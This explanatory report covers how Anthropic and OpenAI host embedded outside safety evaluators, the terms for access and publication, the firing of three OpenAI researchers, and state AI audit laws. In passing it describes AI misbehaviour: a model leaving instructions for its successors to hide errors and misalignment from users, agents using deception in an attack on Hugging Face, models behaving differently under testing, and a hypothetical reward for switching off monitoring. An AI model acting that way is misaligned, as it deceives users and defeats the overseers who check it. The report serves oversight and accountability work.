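Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that even its most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year, so the money probably covers much more than reviewing Anthropic.

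Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it said that the funding should come from a shared pool or from governments, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. This is a fair explanation for a first agreement, since waiting for a shared pool could have meant no evaluator for years. But Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it might be reluctant to publish findings that damage a supplier its staff rely on. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate.

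Anthropic itself chose Accenture, but it has proposed stricter rules for the industry than it applied in this case. According to The Decoder, its proposed legislation would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, presumably apart from the fee. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

The five-year horizon could make Faculty more independent if Anthropic cannot end the work early. When the companies announced the partnership, Anthropic had chosen Faculty and agreed to pay it, but they had not settled what Faculty's staff could see or the terms for reporting and publishing their findings.

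### The bargaining over publication

In October, Reuters reported in a story published in The Indian Express that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Less than a month earlier, Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI had promised assessors "editorial independence". One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

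The companies worried that embedded evaluators would learn trade secrets and might later take them to a rival. One person said the negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would have drawbacks. Observers would undermine the private interviews that METR asks for. If individuals were banned from working for two developers, METR could still send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, but if the ban covered whole organisations, METR could not embed staff at both companies to compare them. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, some developers might also struggle to find one.

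Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators with whom it had an existing relationship that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

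These replies partly confirm the report. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covered only the full text. Reuters saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under a clause like that, a company with no control over an evaluator's conclusions could still stop the evaluator from publishing the confidential facts that support them.

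Anthropic's case for approving the work of new evaluators is not very strong. An evaluator that does not know the company's systems may get facts wrong or fail to recognise a secret. But Anthropic could correct errors by commenting on a draft and protect secrets with a limited redaction right, so it needs neither approval nor a veto for these purposes.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators: independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation.

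### The arrangement announced on 15 October

On 14 October, METR published its own proposed terms, and the next day Anthropic announced that METR's staff had begun work inside the company. Anthropic was also developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described in a story carried by NDTV.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
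| 2 | More information than tier 1 | The evaluator needs no approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic had announced in September as its first embedded evaluator, therefore had less access than METR in October, though Reuters does not say which tier Faculty belongs to. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

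A new evaluator starts with little access and little freedom to publish, and can earn more of both. The tiers seem to reflect how much Anthropic trusts each evaluator. If they were meant only to protect secrets, Anthropic would have more reason to control METR's reports than SecureBio's, because METR sees far more. Basing access on trust makes some sense, but basing freedom to publish on it is harder to justify, because new evaluators have the most to gain from pleasing the company. SecureBio was also not entirely new, since it had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report.

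Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could be as valuable as the hardware, because METR's staff can hear in conversation about problems they would not have known to ask about. The investigators at OpenAI in August had to rely on records that employees collected for them.

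### What METR cannot see or publish

METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has ordinary reasons for these exclusions, since customers expect privacy and a rival could copy an architecture, but each one could hide something relevant to safety. Customer data might show an agent misbehaving outside the company. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often direct part of the investigation, which can make the results privileged. And if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would have less reason to trust monitoring of its written reasoning.

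Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. CNA, in another Reuters story, gives customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as examples. These largely match the material METR is not supposed to see, so redactions would mostly cover information its staff had learned by accident.

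The categories may also include training methods and figures on computing power. In its announcement, Anthropic named compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it cannot publish itself. If Anthropic can remove this information from METR's reports, the embedded team may have to leave out much of its evidence on the company's rate of progress, as METR did in its November study, which began earlier under broader redaction rights.

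A list of categories is easier to enforce than the promise in Amodei's essay that Anthropic would not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. An outsider can rarely prove why a company removed something, but METR can tell whether a passage concerns a protected subject such as architecture. The list does not fully replace his rule, though, because a damaging finding may also concern a protected subject.

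If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can publicly explain why without revealing the missing text. Anthropic would then have to defend a redaction that its own chosen evaluator had called unjustified, which should discourage frivolous ones. But the published terms, as Reuters describes them, give nobody the power to settle the dispute. Readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the passage. An independent person with access to both versions could check whether the redacted passage fell within an agreed category, without judging METR's findings.

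### What remains at Anthropic's discretion

Amodei called for "permanent embedded evaluators", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) also described the promised access as permanent. Reuters' accounts of the October arrangement mention no minimum duration, conditions for renewal or limits on Anthropic's ability to end it. METR's freedom to publish would be much less secure if Anthropic could respond to a critical report by ceasing to host the team. A fixed term, with a public explanation if either side ended it early, would give METR some protection.

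Anthropic also chooses its evaluators and decides when one has earned more access. METR is financially independent enough to refuse poor terms, but a smaller organisation hoping to move up from tier 1 might not be. As a partial remedy, Cotra suggests that evaluators should routinely publish their evidence and methods. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. This works poorly in tier 1, where Anthropic must approve the report.

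Reuters describes no duty for Anthropic to act on METR's findings, answer them by a deadline or delay a release, so under the reported terms Anthropic could release a model the day after METR warned that it was unsafe. Amodei's essay seemed to imply a stronger role for outside evaluators. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and giving outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. Anthropic would have to wait for that confirmation for it to affect a safety decision.

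Anthropic may still make some of these arrangements firmer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. He wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards those principles and hoped to formalise them over time.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison helps explain why evaluators should work on site, since inspectors who stay at a bank learn how it operates and can notice changes that an annual visitor would miss.

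METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it and can only recommend changes. By contrast, federal bank examiners in the United States have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its executives. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

National banks also pay compulsory fees to the federal agency that examines them. This suggests that company funding is not necessarily a problem if the company cannot withhold the money or choose who receives it. Anthropic can do both under its agreement with Accenture.

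Unlike bank examiners, who must generally keep their reports confidential, METR can publish its conclusions and much of its evidence. Its influence depends on this, because employees, customers and legislators can put pressure on Anthropic only if they know what METR found. A redaction therefore weakens METR more than confidentiality weakens an examiner, whose agency can force a bank to fix a problem without the public knowing.

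### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell, the security specialist who objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, also thinks the banking comparison counts against Anthropic. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he notes that large banks have rotating examiners and decades of experience being examined. He still prefers METR's arrangement to nothing, but he calls it a pilot and says the test is whether the number of embedded evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

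That is a reasonable test, especially because METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Six people who could just about keep up in October might fall behind within months.

METR has not promised to check the whole company, and told Reuters that its report would openly describe the scope and limits of its work. Like Krell, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security firm, had no results to judge, but he was more enthusiastic and called the announcement "the best news I've seen all week".

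Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the original commitment but writes that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks developers are doing some good by admitting evaluators, but are withholding some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. The exclusion of model architecture partly supports this view. But between 5 and 15 October, Anthropic moved closer to Amodei's promise on publication, at least for METR.

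There has been little opportunity to see the new terms in use. METR's 20 October and 5 November reports on Anthropic came from work it had begun under other agreements. On 20 November, five weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR's list of risk assessments included none by the embedded team.

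## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. He promised outsiders "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Many AI safety researchers said the access fell far short of what Altman had promised.

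### The September principles

Between the pledge and the pilot, on 22 September, OpenAI published a description of the kind of assessment it wanted, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Ahmad began by defining safety claims and safety cases (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and it must also state the risk that remains. If OpenAI writes its claims this precisely, it will avoid the vagueness that Cotra criticised that month in developers' claims about losing control of AI.

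OpenAI named four areas for assessment:

- **Safety cases** for training, testing, internal use and release. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or cheating.
- **Safeguards**, which assessors would try to defeat with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how the safeguards work.
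- **Dangerous capabilities** in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.
- **Serious incidents** in which a model acted against the company's intentions.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* adds that several assessments could run in parallel, some lasting weeks or months. Under the principles it summarises, the parties should agree on clearly defined requests, and access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual property limits. Assessors should be competent and independent, use transparent methods and protect confidential information when they publish. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

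These principles are more restrictive than Altman's pledge. An employee doesn't normally have to agree on questions with the company before opening a file, and under the principles someone must also decide what access is proportionate to each question. Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI had therefore told outsiders roughly what kind of arrangement to expect.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts it scores as successful. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI companies cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposed requirement could lead to regular outside review, since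 every large run would produce a safety argument to check. The November pilot, a first phase, covers only selected models and one training run.

### What each assessor will examine

Apollo tests whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Transluce, a research lab, evaluates models for safety risks, as METR does. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions of the assessors' assignments, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and on the limits described in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

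| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and some staff | Four months, with agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | What the inside of a model shows during training, to help debug and align it | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
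| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the strength of its monitoring | Checkpoints from the run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss or could do better | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves each of these in advance |

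OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that METR would set its own priorities within its one training run and decide which searches and experiments to try next. METR could look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed, which is closer to the open investigation Cotra wanted than a check of existing claims would be. But OpenAI said only that it intends to do the assessment, and its agreement to METR's second project, another attempt to defeat the monitoring system, was preliminary.

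Goodfire's assignment is the least like an outside review. It will use its own software to help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training, and it will publish some of what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum would class this mostly as supplementation, in which an outsider provides expertise that the developer lacks. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it an unusual reason to stay on good terms with the company.

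The four assignments cover only part of the September list. None is a test of biological, chemical or cyber capabilities or an investigation of a past incident. No assessor's main task is to check whether OpenAI's staff followed the conditions in a safety case. The assessors will learn more about the models and their safeguards than about how managers reach safety decisions.

METR takes no fee for risk assessments. OpenAI will give Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for its tests, but press accounts of the pilot do not say whether OpenAI also pays Apollo, Goodfire or Transluce. Fees may not be the main pressure on assessors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an evaluator also has to ask whether it will stop getting work after an unfavourable report. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase and plans more assessments, so all four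 organisations can hope to be chosen again.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI, looking for subversion, which means a model covertly undermining the methods that keep it, or a later model, under human control. They will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training gave its models no incentive to subvert human control.
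2. Demanding tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) fail to bring subversion out.
3. No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The first report will cover training incentives, and the second will cover the other three claims.

For the first claim, Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and training results, including the model's reasoning and rewards where these are available. It can also query checkpoints saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo could use this material to find attempts in which the model disabled or misled a check, and see whether they still earned a high reward. If such attempts often did, the claim is false for that run. Apollo could then use the checkpoints to see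 whether the behaviour became more common during training. An evaluator with only the finished model could not examine these attempts or track the behaviour through training.

OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. Whether this counts against the first claim depends on whether training rewarded the model for doing it, which the reward records should help determine.

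A model could pass every test for the second claim and still be dangerous. Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier research that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. The developer may also have trained the model on something close to the test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, raised this problem with tests of whether a model resists being shut down. He argued that evaluators need training data and test logs to know whether a developer has trained a model to score well.

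The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose Apollo reads thousands of records of OpenAI's agents at work and finds no attempt at subversion. This is good evidence only if an attempt would have left readable traces, and a model might be able to plan one without writing anything revealing. Apollo could test detection by instructing a model to subvert a task and counting how often the monitors detect it. But a model instructed to misbehave may leave clearer traces than one that learned to misbehave during training.

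A favourable report would also apply only to the models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI had agreed on. If OpenAI steered Apollo towards models it trusted, all four claims could be true of those models without being true of the rest. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, which should at least show readers what the evidence does not cover.

### The common protocols

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the pilot under six headings: scoping and iteration; a secure, on-site environment; oversight and dispute resolution; employee discussions and attestation; conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods; and publication and responsible disclosure periods. The protocols touch on most of the terms that earlier evaluators had to negotiate case by case.

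Scoping determines which material is relevant, and therefore much of what an assessor can access. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise will be as hard to enforce as Amodei's similar one about redactions.

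METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, their two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI escorted them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. These precautions make it harder for secrets to reach rivals, but an escort also makes it harder for employees to approach an assessor discreetly.

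Press coverage has focused on access, with little on how the rules on disputes, conflicts and disclosure periods work. A dispute procedure helps an assessor most if someone other than OpenAI's management makes the final decision. A conflict disclosure lets readers see an assessor's financial and personal ties to the company, and the reported interest in buying Goodfire shows why they would want to. A cooling-off period requires people to wait before taking a job where a conflict could arise. Developers have their own reason to want this wait, because they fear that embedded staff will take secrets to competitors, but a long one could deter researchers from doing the work.

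A responsible disclosure period, a practice borrowed from software security, gives a company time to repair a flaw before outsiders learn of it. The delay makes sense for a gap in a monitoring system, which an agent or an intruder could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's argument is weak, because nobody can exploit a weak argument. In both cases, the assessor needs a date after which it may publish, whether or not OpenAI has finished the repair.

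Apollo has better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer exercise. Those two organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose that it had. Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves.

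### From a conversation to a published finding

Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with OpenAI staff unless the company confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently.

In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that, for two weeks of a training run, the software gave full rewards to attempts in which the model had switched off a monitoring tool. If true, this would count heavily against the first of Apollo's four claims.

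OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If the engineer is not one of them but approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Once Apollo has heard the engineer's account, it can ask OpenAI to attest to it and search the training records at the same time.

| What happens next | What Apollo may publish |
|---|---|
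| OpenAI attests that the rewards were wrong | The fact, except for any confidential details that OpenAI has redacted |
| Apollo finds the faulty rewards in the training records | The fact, without an attestation but with the same possible redactions |
| OpenAI declines to attest, and Apollo cannot confirm the account | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not the engineer's account |

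The rule has advantages. An attestation stops an assessor from publishing rumors or an employee's faulty memory as a finding. It also puts the company on record, and a formal statement that turned out to be false would embarrass OpenAI much more than an engineer's mistaken remark.

However, readers can learn very little from a refusal. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because the engineer was right, or because the answer would reveal a trade secret. The terms Mowshowitz quotes do not specify how much detail Apollo may give about the question. "OpenAI declined to confirm a fact about training rewards" would be a much more useful warning than "OpenAI declined one attestation."

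Asking for an attestation may also expose Apollo's source. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only three people knew about the faulty rewards, OpenAI could probably guess which employee had talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by first searching the training data it has access to, and requesting an attestation only if the search fails.

The rule also weakens interviews as a check on OpenAI. Apollo could question employees who have not seen the company's official answers, as METR did at Anthropic in 2025. But if an employee contradicted the official account, Apollo could publish the contradiction only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence. Interviews can still help Apollo decide what to investigate, which is probably their main use in four months of work.

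### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues would not feel much like an employee. She thinks outsiders need to interview staff because "they tell you what you're missing."

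Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, raises further objections. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and the staff they meet. METR wrote in October that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR's own proposal. Apollo takes a similar position to METR's and calls the pilot a first step towards broader rights.

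Ahmad defended the pilot, writing that the assessors would get deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are important for checking key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally.

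Each side is right about a different kind of question. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs reward records and checkpoints much more than it needs Slack. Few outsiders have ever seen those records or checkpoints at any developer. For questions about the company's conduct, staff messages matter more. An assessor who could read them might have learned of the warning signs that OpenAI's employees saw before the attack on Hugging Face, whereas one with only checkpoints and training data would have needed to know what to ask.

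The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI would start small, but not why it would offer less than Altman promised. OpenAI could look to Anthropic, which a month earlier had given METR's staff nearly as much access as an employee has. OpenAI did go further than Anthropic in one respect, by bringing in four organisations at once.

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, because OpenAI accepted it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but should also say plainly that it does not keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention Altman's September promise. The accord's commitments are weaker, so OpenAI may be meeting them. Mowshowitz reads the omission as a retreat, though he hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step toward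 keeping the stronger promise.

The pilot settles several terms before anyone knows the results, including Apollo's scope, its right to publish and the treatment of what employees tell it. In that sense it is more of a pre-committed review than the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR had to wait for an invitation before each return visit. But OpenAI has not published a trigger for the next phase, and none of the reported terms requires it to change or pause a training run if Apollo finds that one of the four claims is false.

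### Three dismissals

Six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October, they made their case in public posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

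Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

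OpenAI replied that all three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter did not mention. They insisted that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The company gave no details and said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

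Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. Nobody has published the information the researchers allegedly mishandled, the policies they allegedly broke or any written reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot fairly disclose, but a company that wanted to punish its critics could issue the same statement. The two sides seem to agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the case, since OpenAI said only that the misconduct went beyond that contact. They disagree about whether the researchers committed misconduct and whether that was the true reason for firing them.

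In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and others in the field. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI's later actions on the first request are a partial test of whether it did. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR, but five weeks later it signed an agreement with METR. METR's scope is narrower than METR wanted, but no public evidence connects this to the firings.

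The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." The pilot provides some of these rules. A researcher on Apollo's approved list knows that OpenAI has authorised the conversation, which is safer than assuming that talking to evaluators is part of the job. But if an employee who is not on the list wants to report that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before hearing the substance. That procedure works for a technical question about a dataset but poorly for a complaint about OpenAI.

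Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, employees may be reluctant to speak openly, because they must judge their own risk by what they can see. Two colleagues who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation lost their jobs, and both said the company had cited their contact with outsiders. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI said many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

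Balesni's account is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company, while OpenAI has an interest in describing its staff as open. Neither account shows how freely employees will talk to the four assessors. Apollo could provide better evidence by reporting how many employees it asked to interview, how many of them OpenAI approved, how many others came forward on their own, and how many attestations OpenAI declined.

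## Audits and evaluations required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily allow outside evaluations and could stop doing so. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will make one kind of outside review mandatory. Each large frontier developer will have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a version of the auditor's report.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois largely followed the template of California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws but added the audit. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly outside audit, but legislators dropped that requirement. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither New York's law nor California's has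 an equivalent.

### What Illinois requires

The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model and use it internally while selling almost nothing. That start-up would not need an audit.

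The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the Act that sets out the developer's main safety duties. The developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics and follow it. With each new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally.

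The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control. This definition does not cover social harms such as addiction to AI, which AVERI wants auditors to examine.

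Most of this is the kind of compliance review that Anthropic and G42 had promised voluntarily. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. That could let an auditor ask the questions about management that METR could not ask at OpenAI in August 2026.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a weakness that Gujarat's old audit system shared. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the results, and the report must list everyone involved and any conflicts of interest. Illinois does not limit how many years an auditor can serve one developer or require anyone to recheck a sample of the auditor's work.

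The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm such as Accenture, which expects to invest heavily in its partnership with Anthropic.

### What the auditor can see and others can read

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports showed that this right is valuable.

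The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but "materials" more naturally means documents. The developer may also restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. These precautions protect secrets but would make a large set of records much harder to analyse.

Employees have no specific protection when they talk to the auditor. The Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor. An employee who feared dismissal would be safer taking evidence to the attorney general.

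Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

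A developer therefore cannot lawfully remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But "trade secrets" could cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November study. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic can publicly dispute a redaction. The Illinois Act doesn't give auditors that right, and it lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on them.

State officials may learn little more than the public. They can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact it first. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one in some cases. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, which preserves it for a possible lawsuit.

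### Penalties and incidents

The attorney general can sue a large developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A critical audit could become evidence in court, which may be the bigger change. METR's reviews of Anthropic had no such role. But the Act does not let officials delay a release or order a developer to fix the problems an auditor finds. It also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

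The developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but a serious incident does not trigger an extra audit. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and would count only if OpenAI's agents had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR's findings on deception were mixed, so it is unclear whether the attack would qualify.

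### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an outside check of that compliance would probably be a covered audit, while a test of a model's capabilities probably would not be.

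Registered auditors must tell the client about any gaps in their evidence or access and keep their records for ten years. They cannot audit a control they materially helped to design. This restriction could affect METR if it wanted to carry out a covered audit, because it has advised AI companies on their safety policies.

An individual cannot seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit, and cannot audit a company where they did closely related work in the previous 12 months. Earlier versions of the law also made auditors wait 12 months before joining a client. The final law dropped that requirement, so someone could complete a favourable audit and apply for a job with the client immediately afterwards.

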